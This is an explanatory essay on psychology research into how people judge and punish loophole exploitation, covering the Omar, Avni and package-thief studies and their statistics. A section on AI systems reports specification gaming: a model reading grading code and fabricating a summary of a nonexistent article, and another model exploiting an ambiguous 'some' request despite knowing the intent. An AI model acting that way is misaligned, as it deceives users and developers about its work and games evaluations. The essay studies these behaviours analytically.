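# How adults judge and punish people who exploit loopholes

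## What a loophole is, and what it means to judge one

A loophole is an act that satisfies the wording of a request or rule while knowingly defeating its purpose. The word is used mostly in tax and contract law, but loopholes arise wherever one person tells another what to do. In the past few years, psychologists have begun to measure how people judge them. In one of their test cases, Omar is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen, and his housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen. Omar could take the ball outside, ignore his housemate and keep bouncing it, or move to the living room and bounce it there.

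Those three endings come from an experiment with adults in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023). Going outside is compliance, because Omar does what the speaker meant. Carrying on is open refusal, which the research papers call non-compliance. He doesn't do what the housemate asked, and he doesn't pretend otherwise. The living room ending is the loophole. Adults expect it to bring Omar more trouble than compliance and less than open refusal. What that result means depends on what counts as a loophole and on what "trouble" measures.

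### The parts of a loophole

According to Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, exploiting a loophole requires a listener who understands what the speaker wants, has a conflicting goal, and acts on a reading that the words allow but the speaker didn't intend. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, divide the same skill a little more finely. Their agent has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, see that the two are incompatible, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous.

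Bridgers and colleagues also sketched how a listener might arrive at a loophole. They started from Rational Speech Acts, a family of models in which a listener works out what a speaker means by reasoning about why the speaker chose those words. Omar first interprets the request in the ordinary way and infers the housemate's goal, which might be quiet, or unbroken plates. He plans an action that would serve that goal and sees that he won't enjoy it. He then goes back over the other meanings the words could carry, weights them by how useful each would be to him, and acts as though the housemate had meant the most useful one. This was a proposal for a model, to be compared with people's behaviour later. In it, Omar looks for a loophole only after he has understood what the housemate wants.

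A clash of goals probably isn't enough to make someone use a loophole, since a person who can refuse without consequences has little reason to be clever. The group's later article, *Loopholes* (2025), found that people expect others to use loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences, and that loopholes are most common towards equals and superiors. The article opens with a story from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block several thousand marching mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as a barricade, then kept perfectly still while the marchers ducked underneath. Few readers will want to blame the Cossacks, but they still used a loophole, because the definition doesn't require the defeated purpose to be a good one.

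### Honest mistakes

If Omar had really thought that the housemate cared only about the kitchen floor, bouncing the ball in the living room would have been a mistake, not a loophole. Mistakes and loopholes can look identical from the outside. Bridgers and colleagues faced this problem when they surveyed 260 parents about their children's loopholes. Some parents said their child first used one at age two, but the researchers thought it more likely that those toddlers had simply misunderstood.

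The problem also affects the experiments. Bridgers and colleagues didn't tell their participants what the child in each story had intended. One nine-year-old judged a child who was told to stop playing on an Xbox and switched to a PlayStation. The participant said the child would be in no trouble if he "might have been confused", and in a little trouble if he did it deliberately. So people's judgments could be mild partly because they aren't sure they are looking at a loophole. Parece and colleagues doubt that this explains much when the characters are adults. They point out that nobody would believe that a teenager who put headphones on his head but kept the music blaring from the speakers had misunderstood.

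Choi and colleagues used two direct checks for understanding on AI language models. In the first, a model had to keep as many objects as it could while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. The loophole is to hand over exactly one. The researchers separately asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta released in 2024, answered correctly every time but still handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. The second check tested for selective reading of tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be bracketed in two ways. The researchers gave each example twice with the tax rates swapped. A model that honestly favours one bracketing gets the better tax result in only one version, while a model that exploits the loophole switches bracketing to get it in both. Most studies of human judgment lack checks like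 these and rely on the story to make the actor's knowledge obvious.

### Letter and spirit

People usually discuss rules, as opposed to requests between housemates, in terms of the letter and the spirit. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, define the letter as a law's literal meaning and the spirit as its *perceived* intention. Lawmakers may forget what a law was for, and citizens may disagree about it. Garcia and colleagues give the example of the 2010 US health-care law, which supporters see as an attempt to provide care for everyone and opponents may see as an expansion of government. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is a loophole, because they attribute different purposes to the rule.

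Someone who exploits a loophole obeys the letter of a rule, meaning its words, but violates its spirit, or purpose. Much of the research on "letter versus spirit" concerns the reverse case, in which someone breaks the letter but roughly respects the spirit. Garcia and colleagues asked some participants to imagine driving at 57 miles per hour on a rural road with a limit of 55, under a law that gives safety as its reason. Three quarters said that this was illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. Omar has done the opposite, so this result can't explain why he is treated leniently. If anything, it makes his case more puzzling, because if people care so much about the spirit, they should give little credit for obeying the letter to someone who violates the spirit on purpose.

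### What studies measure

Researchers have asked about loopholes and neighbouring kinds of wrongdoing in several ways.

| Measure | What the participant answers or does |
|---|---|
| Expected trouble | Predicts how much trouble the actor will get into |
| Upset | Predicts how upset the speaker will be |
| Amusement | Predicts how funny the speaker will find it |
| Wrongness | Says how wrong the act was |
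| Blame | Says how much blame the person deserves |
| Rule-breaking | Says whether the actor broke the rule |
| Deserved punishment | Recommends a penalty, or says how much punishment is due |
| Costly punishment | Gives up money or comfort to make the actor worse off |

The top three rows are predictions of how somebody else will react. When Parece and colleagues ask how much trouble Omar will get into with his housemate, on a scale from 0 to 10, a participant can think Omar is completely in the wrong and still give a low number, because the housemate is easygoing, can't do much about it, or will laugh. Expected trouble is a good measure for studying why people use loopholes, since people deciding how to dodge a request care about the likely consequences. It's a weaker guide to what the participant thinks of Omar. A longer version of *Skirting the Sacred* added an experiment with 453 participants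 on blame, permissibility and offense, which comes closer to measuring that.

Judgments of wrongness and blame can differ. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology of moral judgment, Malle (2021) argues that wrongness is a judgment of an intentional act that violates a norm, while blame is a judgment of a person that also takes into account what they caused, why they did it, and what they could have prevented. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in a later review, *Mental states*. Judgments of wrongness depend chiefly on what the actor wanted and believed, so people judge a failed attempt to do harm about as wrong as a successful one. Blame and punishment also depend on intentions, but they increase with the damage.

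This suggests that ratings of wrongness and blame could differ in the kitchen example. Omar acts deliberately and knows what the housemate wants in both the loophole and the refusal, so there is fairly little reason to expect a gap in wrongness. But the living-room version at least clears the kitchen, and if the housemate was worried about the plates, Omar has delivered most of what the request was for. People might therefore blame him less for the loophole because it does less harm, not because they are indulgent towards cleverness. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to hold the harm constant or measure it.

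Wrongness and blame are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Malle reports studies in which participants gave nearly the same ratings whether the question used the word "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and he warns that participants reinterpret a question that doesn't fit the story. A difference between wrongness and blame ratings is informative, but similar ratings are only weak evidence that people judge the two in the same way.

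Judging whether the actor *broke the rule* is also different from judging whether they are to blame. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) described a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs about barking at the customers. Participants judged whether various visitors had broken the rule, and 48% of those who read about a guide dog said yes. The question is about the rule's scope, so a participant can say yes without holding anything against the dog's owner. With a loophole, a participant can consistently judge that the actor broke no rule but is still to blame. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) found across 15 countries that people rely more on a rule's letter than its spirit when they decide what violates it. Yet as Parece and colleagues summarise that work, people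 also hold that someone who keeps the letter but breaks the spirit is morally blameworthy.

What people say and what they do differ most when the measure is punishment. Participants give up nothing by saying how much punishment someone deserves, but in economic games researchers can make them pay to punish. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets any money. According to Malle's review, people reject offers of 8 to 2 or worse about half the time, so people will pay to punish unfairness. But they punish less when they can express disapproval in another way, such as by sending a note. In one experiment, about 40% of people said they intended to punish an unfair player later, but far fewer did so once they had a way out. Outside the laboratory, fewer than 15% of people ask a stranger to pick up dropped litter. People who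 assign a small penalty for a loophole on a questionnaire could easily impose none in real life.

### AI systems and the people who rate them

Engineers call their version of the problem specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define it as an action that a model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. (Many people call this "reward hacking", particularly when the score is a reward during training.) In one of their tests, a model had to complete a batch of written tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, noticed this, read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. The definition doesn't require knowledge, so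 a system that stumbles on a high-scoring trick is gaming its specification just as much as one that reasons its way there, whereas a person who stumbles on the living room hasn't used a loophole. In 2021 Bridgers and colleagues wrote that machines no more misunderstand wilfully than a bridge falls down out of laziness. The comparison looks weaker now that models can state what a user wants, and write out their reasoning about the ambiguity, before taking the narrower reading.

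Human judgment matters because developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no program can reliably check whether a letter is tactful or a summary is fair. So the developer shows a rater two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. After collecting many of these comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer, then repeatedly adjusts the AI system so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though in some versions another AI model replaces the human rater. Nobody writes a rule about loopholes during this process. If raters tend to prefer a response that games the task over the alternative, training makes gaming more likely, whether the raters approved of the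 trick, were indifferent to it or never noticed it.

### Intermediate on what, and lenient compared with what?

The claim that people judge loopholes less harshly than refusal is thus incomplete without a measure and the size of the difference, which depends on the question format. A one-point gap between separate ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 sounds minor, but if nearly everyone agrees on the direction of that gap, nearly everyone will pick the same option when they have to choose between the two, as raters usually do.

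Leniency here means how much less harshly people judge a loophole than open refusal in the same situation. This difference doesn't show that anyone has made an error. A milder judgment may be right if the loophole does less damage, or if the request was a bad one, as the Cossacks might have said. Calling the judgment *too* lenient requires a further standard, such as the harm done or the penalty that would stop the actor from doing it again.

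The comparison with refusal is also the awkward one for AI systems. The model with the empty file could have reported that the task description was missing, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues counted as honest behaviour. Such a report superficially resembles open refusal, because the work is openly left undone. A rater who applied the ranking from the kitchen example would therefore prefer the invented summary. Perhaps few raters would, at least if they knew the file was empty, because being unable to do a task is different from refusing to do it, as Omar did. But a rater who sees only a fluent summary next to an apology may not know which of the two should be penalised.

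## Ratings of everyday loopholes

Adults first rated loopholes in a small study about parents and children. In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues recruited 55 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and had them read nine short stories. In each story, a parent asks a child to do something, and the child complies, openly refuses or finds a loophole. Participants predicted how the parent would react. The researchers based the stories on anecdotes from their earlier survey of parents.

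### Avni's floor

In one story, Avni's mother tells her, "When I come back, I don't want to see anything on the floor." In the loophole ending, Avni moves everything onto her bed, and her mother returns and sees this. Avni would put her things away if she were complying, or leave them on the floor if she were openly defying her mother.

A workshop version of the study, also from 2021 and also called *Loopholes*, gives the wording of the questions. Participants completed three sentences by picking phrases from menus. They chose how much trouble Avni would get into ("no trouble", "a little bit of trouble", "trouble" or "a lot of trouble"), how upset her mother felt about what Avni did (from "not upset" to "very upset"), and how funny her mother thought it was (from "not funny" to "very funny"). The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3.

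On average, participants expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal and the parent to be 0.68 points less upset. Given the standard error of 0.09, the real gap in trouble for stories like these is probably between about 0.5 and 0.8. The average gap in trouble is roughly two thirds of one step on the menu. For example, if refusing usually got Avni "trouble", about two people in three would choose "a little bit of trouble" for the loophole, and the third would still choose "trouble".

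The gap of 0.65 is only a rough measure, because scoring the phrases from 0 to 3 treats all the steps as equal, and a child may care much more about the step from no trouble to a little than about the step from trouble to a lot. The gap also comes from comparing different people's answers to the same story, since each participant read three stories with each ending but never the same story with two endings. The regression used for this comparison allows for some participants being harsher and some stories being more serious. This design prevented participants from comparing Avni's loophole directly with her refusal and deciding that one had to be worse. But they saw all three kinds of behaviour during the survey, and many could have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

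Adults expected a loophole to bring less trouble than refusing the same request, but it could bring more than refusing a different one. In another story, a parent tells a child not to go outside alone, and the child goes out with the dog. Adults expected this loophole to bring more trouble than open refusal did in a story about a child who wasn't supposed to eat all the popcorn. Presumably, as Bridgers and colleagues say, worse things can happen to a child outdoors without an adult than to one who has eaten too much.

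The loopholes also differ in how far they achieve what the parent wanted. Avni's floor is clear, so her mother could vacuum it. In another story, a parent tells a child to put down a tablet, and the child puts it down but keeps looking at it, so the parent gets nothing they wanted. If adults are lenient mainly to reward partial compliance, they should show almost no leniency in the tablet story. The 0.65 is an average over all nine stories, so it can't show whether this happens.

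### Do adults recognise a loophole?

The stories don't state what the child intended, so participants may have judged some of the children leniently because they thought the children were confused. The earlier survey of parents provides some evidence against this. Before answering questions about their own children, the parents read a definition of loopholes and classified two stories. In one, a mother says "No more Xbox tonight", and her daughter Nia puts the Xbox away and plays on her PlayStation. Parents could classify this as a loophole, a genuine misunderstanding, or ignoring or refusing, or answer that nothing fitted or that they weren't sure. The loophole option stated that Nia had understood what her mother wanted, and 93% of parents chose it.

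The nine-year-old who suspected confusion was judging almost the same story, so adults seem less charitable. However, the parents had just read four examples of loopholes, which must have brought the idea to mind easily. The 55 adults in the rating study had not read those examples, and some of them probably gave the child the benefit of the doubt.

In the group's 2025 article in *Cognition*, which covered more than parents and children, people reliably distinguished loopholes from both compliance and refusal. They therefore appear to treat a loophole as a third kind of response, and the intermediate ratings are unlikely to be just an average of some people who see obedience and others who see defiance.

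### Bosses, coworkers and subordinates

Choi and colleagues reused the 36 stories from the 2025 article to test language models. In one story they describe, somebody asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper". The worker can fill it, refuse, or add a single sheet. The request comes from the worker's boss in one version, a coworker in another, and a subordinate in a third. The rest of the story is the same, so any difference in results must come from the relationship. In other stories, a father asks for help with the dishes, and a professor tells a teaching assistant to "start reading" a chapter before the next class.

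The tendency to use loopholes on equals and superiors fits fairly well with the article's other finding, that people expect loopholes when refusing would have bad consequences. A boss can punish a worker for refusing, whereas a worker can usually just say no to a subordinate. Choi and colleagues suggest that fear of the consequences might also stop someone from using a loophole on a boss. That's plausible for a nervous employee, but it doesn't seem to be the overall pattern. People who don't dare refuse can still either comply or find a loophole, and apparently a fair number choose the loophole.

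How often people use loopholes on their bosses doesn't show how forgiving bosses are. The speaker in the 2021 stories is always a parent, so those stories can't show whether power affects leniency. Parece and colleagues found the same leniency among adults (about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10) in their neutral stories, where six speakers were the listener's equals and six were superiors. But the relationship in each story was fixed, so a difference between bosses and housemates could come from their power or from the plot. None of the stories had a superior dodging a subordinate's request.

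Power may also change the measured gap even if it doesn't affect anyone's moral opinion. A coworker can't do much to a person who refuses to fill the printer, so expected trouble would be low for refusal and couldn't fall much further for adding a single sheet. A boss can do a lot, so a larger gap in expected trouble with a boss might only reflect the greater range of punishments available.

Choi and colleagues put language models in the listener's position and had them choose one of the three responses. Unlike people, the models showed no consistent relation between the speaker's power and how often they picked the loophole. They mostly identified the speaker's intent, with the three closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recognizing compliance as the intended response in 87% to 96% of trials. But the experiment gave the models little reason to treat a boss differently from a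 coworker, because each trial was a single exchange with no feedback, and the boss couldn't retaliate.

### Expected trouble is not blame

None of the three sentences about Avni measures the participant's own opinion of her, so the 0.65-point gap is a difference in expected trouble, not in blame.

The objection matters only if something softens the mother's reaction to the loophole in particular, without softening the participant's own opinion. If participants simply imagined a lenient mother, she would be lenient about refusal too, so the gap between her two reactions needn't change. Embarrassment could soften her reaction to the loophole alone. Avni's mother chose the words, and she may feel that she can't fairly punish a child for doing what she said. A bystander who didn't give the order has no reason to feel embarrassed. Some parents in the survey did say that they couldn't really punish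 a loophole, though the reason they gave was that "people do it all the time".

The ratings of upset are evidence against this explanation, at least as a full account. If Avni's mother only felt less able to punish Avni, she would punish the loophole less and still be just as annoyed by it. But participants expected upset to fall by about as much as trouble, which suggests they thought the parent would mind less. They may just have kept their answers consistent, though, since they answered all three questions about each story together. To find out whether participants themselves blame Avni less, researchers still have to ask them.

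The predictions might also be wrong. The researchers didn't observe parents' responses, and the parents surveyed said that children who use loopholes do so once every few days to once every few weeks. Parents may find loopholes less funny with repetition. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that as children get older, the trick loses its novelty and a real misunderstanding becomes harder to believe, which might be one reason parents report that the behaviour tapers off around nine or ten. If so, ratings of a single incident would overstate how well loopholes work when children use them repeatedly.

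On the other hand, Avni's mother sees exactly what happened. Outside the experiment, many loopholes probably go unnoticed, while open refusal is hard to miss. People deciding whether to use a loophole consider the chance of being caught as well as the reaction afterwards, so loopholes could have a larger advantage over refusal in real life than in the ratings.

### Is it because loopholes are funny?

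Participants expected parents to find loopholes funnier than either alternative, by 0.65 points compared with compliance and 0.77 points compared with refusal. This matches the survey, in which some parents wrote that loopholes made them laugh because of the "added brainpower". Bridgers and colleagues also ran a pilot with 20 children. Eight smiled or laughed at a loophole, compared with one at compliance and one at refusal. Parents might punish a loophole lightly just because they find it funny.

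Experiments by Parece and colleagues give some support to the idea that amusement makes people more lenient, since amusement and leniency both fell when the stories involved moral violations. But those stories also involved more serious wrongs, which could have reduced both. The causation could also run the other way, since people are probably more willing to laugh at misbehaviour they already regard as harmless.

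The 2021 averages can't separate these possibilities. Researchers could check whether the participants who expected the most amusement also expected the least trouble for the same loophole. A better test would be to write loopholes that are as harmless as Avni's but tedious, and see whether the gap remains. If amusement explains most of the gap, people should show little leniency toward dull loopholes, including most of those in tax law.

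### American participants and mild stories

All 55 adults lived in the US and spoke fluent English. Their average age was 32.5, and 64% were White. The 360 adults who gave ratings to Parece and colleagues were also US residents from Prolific, so that study is a useful replication with a larger sample but tells us little about other countries. No adults outside the US seem to have rated these stories, and it's hard to guess how they would. Where parents and bosses expect strict obedience, people might consider a loophole nearly as insolent as a refusal. Or they might find refusal so shocking that the gap between the two ratings would be wider than in the US.

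Other studies by the same researchers have mostly extended the work to children. *Learning Loopholes* found, across four studies with 733 participants in the US, that children aged four to ten also expect loopholes to bring less trouble than refusal. In *Exploring Loophole Behavior*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2024) surveyed parents of 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic children and found no difference between the groups in how likely the children were to use loopholes or in how the behaviour developed with age. This is evidence that autistic children can do the social reasoning that a loophole requires, but it doesn't show how autistic adults would judge someone else's loophole.

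The choice of stories is probably a bigger limitation than the choice of participants. Parents in the survey contributed 256 anecdotes, 206 of them about loopholes, and the nine stories drew on these. Parents who volunteer a story about their child are likely to pick an entertaining one in which nobody got hurt, so the 0.65 describes the sort of loophole that people enjoy retelling. Bridgers and colleagues doubted that the figure would hold everywhere. They thought that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her might get into even more trouble than if he had carried on hitting.

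## Loopholes that break moral rules

A boy who kicks his sister after his parent tells him to stop hitting her has found a loophole, but he is still hurting her. Parece and colleagues suspected that people stop being lenient in cases like this. In their example, a man finds out that his wife is having an affair and tells her to stop seeing Bill. She leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted. This seemed even more outrageous to the researchers than a plain refusal. They predicted that using a loophole that violates a moral principle would get someone into at least as much trouble as refusing, possibly more, and that people wouldn't find it funny.

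### The package thief

They tested this with 360 US adults, after excluding 37 others, mostly for failing an attention check. Half read 12 neutral stories, in which neither the loophole nor the refusal violates a moral principle. The story about Omar and his basketball was one of these. The other half read 12 moral stories, in which both the loophole and the refusal violate a moral principle.

In one of the moral stories, Finn is out walking with friends when he notices a lot of packages on a neighbour's porch. Nobody is home, so he takes one. A friend tells him, "Put that package back." If Finn complies, he puts it back and carries on with his walk, and if he refuses, he takes it home. In the loophole ending, he puts it back and takes a different package home.

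Each participant read four stories that ended in compliance, four that ended in a loophole and four that ended in refusal, but never two endings of the same story. About 60 people read each ending of each story. Participants rated how much trouble the actor would get into with the speaker, how upset the speaker would be, and how funny the speaker would find it, all from 0 to 10. In Finn's story the speaker is his friend, so the trouble rating doesn't cover what the neighbour or the police might do to him.

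| Rating | Stories | Loophole minus compliance | Loophole minus refusal | Position between compliance (0%) and refusal (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | Neutral | +4.30 | −1.14 | 79% |
| Trouble | Moral | +5.06 | −0.25 | 95% |
| Upset | Neutral | +4.76 | −1.28 | 79% |
| Upset | Moral | +5.03 | −0.30 | 94% |
| Funniness | Neutral | +1.11 | +1.13 | |
| Funniness | Moral | −0.13 | +0.15 | |

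The percentages show where a loophole falls between compliance (0%) and refusal (100%). In the neutral stories, using a loophole brought 4.30 points more trouble than complying, and refusing brought another 1.14, for a total of 5.44. The loophole therefore brought 79% of the extra trouble that refusing did. Calling loopholes "intermediate" is accurate but can mislead, because even in harmless situations they are much closer to refusal than to compliance. Omar avoids about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusing would have brought him, while an actor who uses a loophole in the moral stories avoids only about a twentieth.

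The neutral stories replicate the direction of the 2021 result with Avni and the other children, but the size is harder to compare. The 2021 gap in trouble was 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3, or 22% of the scale, while the gap here was 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 11%. The change of format could easily account for this difference, since the earlier participants chose between four phrases and these participants chose numbers. Adults may also get less indulgence than children do.

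Participants rated loopholes more than a point funnier than compliance or refusal in the neutral stories, but in the moral stories they rated all three about the same, and none as very funny.

### Where the extra trouble comes from

All three responses brought more trouble in the moral stories than in the neutral ones. The increase was 2.01 points for loopholes and, calculated from the other coefficients, about 1.12 for refusal and 1.25 for compliance. Compliance may bring extra trouble because it comes after the wrongdoing. By the time his friend speaks, Finn has already taken a package from someone's porch, and putting it back doesn't change the fact that he was willing to steal it. The ratings of upset, which rose by nearly 1.8 points for compliance, also fit this explanation.

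Participants judged the actor more harshly in moral stories whatever the actor did, but the increase was about 0.9 points larger for loopholes than for refusals. If they had simply added a fixed penalty for stealing to their judgment of dodging a friend's request, ratings of loopholes and refusals would have risen by the same amount, and the gap between them would still be 1.14 points.

Some of the shrinkage might come from the scale's upper limit. Compliance can't average less than zero, so refusal in the moral stories must have averaged at least 6.6 out of 10, and it may have been a good deal higher. Participants who gave moral loopholes a 9 or a 10 had little or no room to rate refusals any worse. The second experiment helps address this problem because it didn't use a scale.

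There is also reason to think the rise of 2.01 is too small. No participant saw both kinds of story, and people tend to rate things relative to the others in front of them. Someone who has just read about thefts and betrayals may give Finn a 7, when the same person would have given him a 10 among stories about basketballs and loud music. This problem affects the comparison of loopholes with refusals less, since each participant rated both, though for different stories.

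### "As bad as" refusal?

The 0.25-point gap in the moral stories wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Parece and colleagues describe the ratings of loopholes and refusals there as equal, and the abstract of the expanded preprint calls loopholes in moral contexts as bad as non-compliance. The ratings aren't enough to establish this, because a result can also fail to reach significance when the experiment is too imprecise to detect a difference. With a standard error of 0.18, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.13 to 0.63. At the lower end, people would expect slightly more trouble from a loophole than from refusing. At the upper end, they would still show more than half of the leniency they show in neutral stories, and the loophole would be about 89% of the way to refusal instead of 95%.

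There is much stronger evidence that leniency shrinks in the moral stories than that it disappears. The gap in trouble was 0.89 points smaller in the moral stories than in the neutral ones, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.42. The gap in upset was 0.98 points smaller.

Recruiting more participants wouldn't have narrowed these intervals by much, and another hundred would have helped less than another dozen stories. The regression treats the 24 stories as a sample from all the stories somebody could have written, which is right if the aim is to learn about moral loopholes in general and not just these particular stories. Most of the uncertainty then comes from differences between stories, and 12 of each kind isn't many.

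### Choosing between the two

In the first experiment, participants who read about Finn swapping packages didn't read the version in which he just walks off with the first one. So nothing prompted them to think that the swap was at least a gesture towards what his friend had asked, or that it added an insult to the theft. Parece and colleagues wondered whether a direct comparison would make moral loopholes look worse than refusal. They gave 150 new participants the same stories, with the loophole and the refusal side by side, and made them choose which would get the listener into more trouble with the speaker.

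The results come from a logistic regression, which expresses them as log-odds of picking the loophole as the worse act. The coefficient was −1.700 for the neutral stories and −0.748 for the moral ones. To get the odds, raise *e* to the power of the coefficient, and to get the share of choices, divide the odds by one plus the odds:

- Neutral stories: odds of 0.183, so participants picked the loophole about 15% of the time and refusal about 85%.
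- Moral stories: odds of 0.473, so they picked the loophole about 32% of the time and refusal about 68%.

The moral context again made loopholes look worse, and this time the limit of a rating scale can't explain the result. But participants still picked refusal as the worse act in about two thirds of their answers to the moral stories, even though the separate ratings of the two acts in those stories had differed by only a quarter of a point.

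These two results can both be true, because a rating measures how far apart two acts are, while a choice only records which one a person thinks is worse. Suppose that 68% of people think refusal is worse than the loophole by 0.7 points, and the other 32% think the loophole is worse by the same amount. Most of this disagreement cancels out in the average, leaving a gap of (0.68 − 0.32) × 0.7, or 0.25 points, which is what the first experiment found. For the neutral stories, an 85 to 15 split produces the observed gap of 1.14 if the typical difference is about 1.65 points.

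If this is roughly what happened, the moral context had two effects. More people thought the loophole was the worse act, and people on both sides saw less difference between the two acts. The ratings combine these effects, but the choices show mainly the first, so they can make a slight preference look like a strong one. This is a problem for anyone who uses such choices to train an AI system.

The lack of a "same" option also matters, though it can't have created the majority by itself. If everyone who saw no difference had picked at random, their answers would have pulled the shares towards 50%. A 68% share could then come from 36% of people who thought refusal was worse and 64% who picked at random. But people with no strong view often look for something to break the tie, such as the thought that Finn "did at least put the first one back". That thought could decide which ending they pick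 even if it doesn't change their rating of him.

Another possible tiebreaker is that refusal breaks an explicit instruction. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes research in which people judged the same behaviour to be more morally wrong when they learned that it was illegal. Finn steals in both endings but disobeys his friend's actual words in only one. If breaking a stated rule makes an act seem worse than its harm alone would, people should still be somewhat lenient towards loopholes, even in moral situations. But a friend's order doesn't have the authority of a law, so this is only a plausible guess about why the share stopped at 32%.

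The two experiments give different estimates of how much leniency remains in moral stories. In the choices, the coefficient for moral stories is 44% of the size of the coefficient for neutral stories. In the ratings, the gap in trouble for moral stories is 22% of the gap for neutral stories, but the interval extends to about 55%. The comparison is rough because log-odds and points of trouble are different units. Still, both sets of results are compatible with leniency falling by more than half without reaching zero, and neither needs an unusual explanation.

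The second experiment is statistically weaker than it appears. Its standard errors are what you would get from about 900 independent answers in each condition, but about 75 people in each condition answered questions about the same 12 stories, and answers about the same story tend to be similar. If, say, a tenth of the variation in answers came from differences between the stories, the correct standard errors would be nearly three times as large. The 95% interval for the moral share would then be about 24% to 41%, rather than the 29% to 35% that the published figures imply. The main conclusions would still hold, because the share would be below half and the difference between neutral and moral stories would be almost three standard errors from zero.

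Parece and colleagues say they were surprised not to find a reversal. One of their suggestions is that refusal sets a limit on how bad a response can seem. If you have been told to put the package back, nothing you do with it can be a worse answer than keeping it. This is different from running out of numbers on a scale. Another suggestion is that they didn't explore enough cases, which probably deserves attention given how few stories there were. Even with an average of 32%, most people could have picked the loophole in an individual story, and the affair with Ted is a good candidate.

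### Blame, permissibility and offense

In a story like Finn's, how much trouble people expect him to get into is an especially weak guide to how wrong they think he was, because his friend can't do much about the theft except complain.

The expanded preprint's experiment on blame, permissibility and offense partly avoids this problem. Parece and colleagues again found that the moral context affected loopholes differently, so the change in expected trouble probably doesn't just reflect what people think friends, housemates and bosses are willing to do about misbehaviour.

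The finding doesn't show whether people blame someone who uses a moral loophole as much as someone who refuses. A differential effect means that the difference between the two acts changes with the context, which would happen if leniency went from large to small, from small to nothing, or from small to slightly negative. In the first case, people would still think somewhat better of Finn for swapping the packages than for refusing, while in the last they would think slightly worse of him. The forced choices make it unlikely that leniency disappears completely in expected trouble, but the same may not be true of blame.

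The three new measures may well give different results. Permissibility is about the act, so someone could call Omar's loophole permissible and still blame him for it. Offense is about how the speaker has been treated, and a loophole could be more offensive than refusal because it treats the speaker's words as something to play with. In the story of the affair, the wife is unfaithful whether she stays with Bill or moves on to Ted, but the second version outraged the researchers because it turned her husband's request into a joke. If people ever judge loopholes to be worse than refusal, the difference would probably appear in the measure of offense.

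Combining the three would be risky for the same reason. A person might find a loophole more permissible than refusal but also more offensive, and averaging the two answers would suggest that they saw no difference.

### What made the stories moral

Parece and colleagues took inspiration for the neutral stories from real anecdotes, but built the moral ones around Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The moral stories covered harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. People mostly retell loopholes that were funny and harmless, so the two sets probably also differ in tone for reasons unrelated to morality.

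The stories also differ in how much the speaker gets. Omar's loophole at least clears the kitchen, but when Finn swaps packages, his neighbour is still missing one. Only Finn benefits, and he may even have chosen a better parcel. If the other moral stories resemble this one, participants could have been less lenient because moral loopholes achieve less of what the speaker wanted. Parece and colleagues suspect that a difference in harm may explain their result, and they reject plausible deniability as a circular explanation, but they didn't measure either one.

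Another difference is that Finn's act was wrong before anybody said anything. Omar did nothing wrong by bouncing a ball until his housemate objected. The request gave him a reason to stop, so it makes some sense that its exact wording should affect how people judge him. Finn already had a duty not to take his neighbour's package, and his friend only reminded him of it. He would have had that duty even if the reminder had been badly worded or missing. The researchers make a related point, that the technical request may matter less once the listener's behaviour is itself a problem.

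This means that "moral" might really mean something narrower, such as "already forbidden". The two usually go together, but not always. If Omar's housemate asks him to stop because she has a migraine, moving to the next room would hurt her, even though he had no reason to stop before she asked. Responses to a story like that would show whether people stop being lenient whenever a loophole hurts someone, or only when the actor had a duty that didn't come from the request.

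A better-controlled experiment would keep the words and the loophole and change one fact. The packages could, for example, be free samples on a table outside a shop. Finn takes one, his friend thinks he's being greedy and tells him to put it back, and he puts it back and takes another. The instruction and the trick are the same as in the original story, but nobody loses anything. If people were much more lenient about the samples than about the porch, the difference could hardly be due to the wording or the wit of the loophole. With 12 such pairs, the comparison between neutral and moral contexts would no longer depend on how well two unrelated sets of stories matched.

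Seriousness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Stealing is worse than bouncing a ball, and people might be less lenient when more is at stake, whether or not the stakes are moral. To separate morality from stakes, an experiment needs trivial moral wrongs, such as taking a colleague's biscuit, and loopholes that have serious consequences but wrong nobody, such as a man evading his trainer's instructions and ruining his own chances in a race. If people are lenient about the biscuit and harsh about the race, then stakes matter more than morality.

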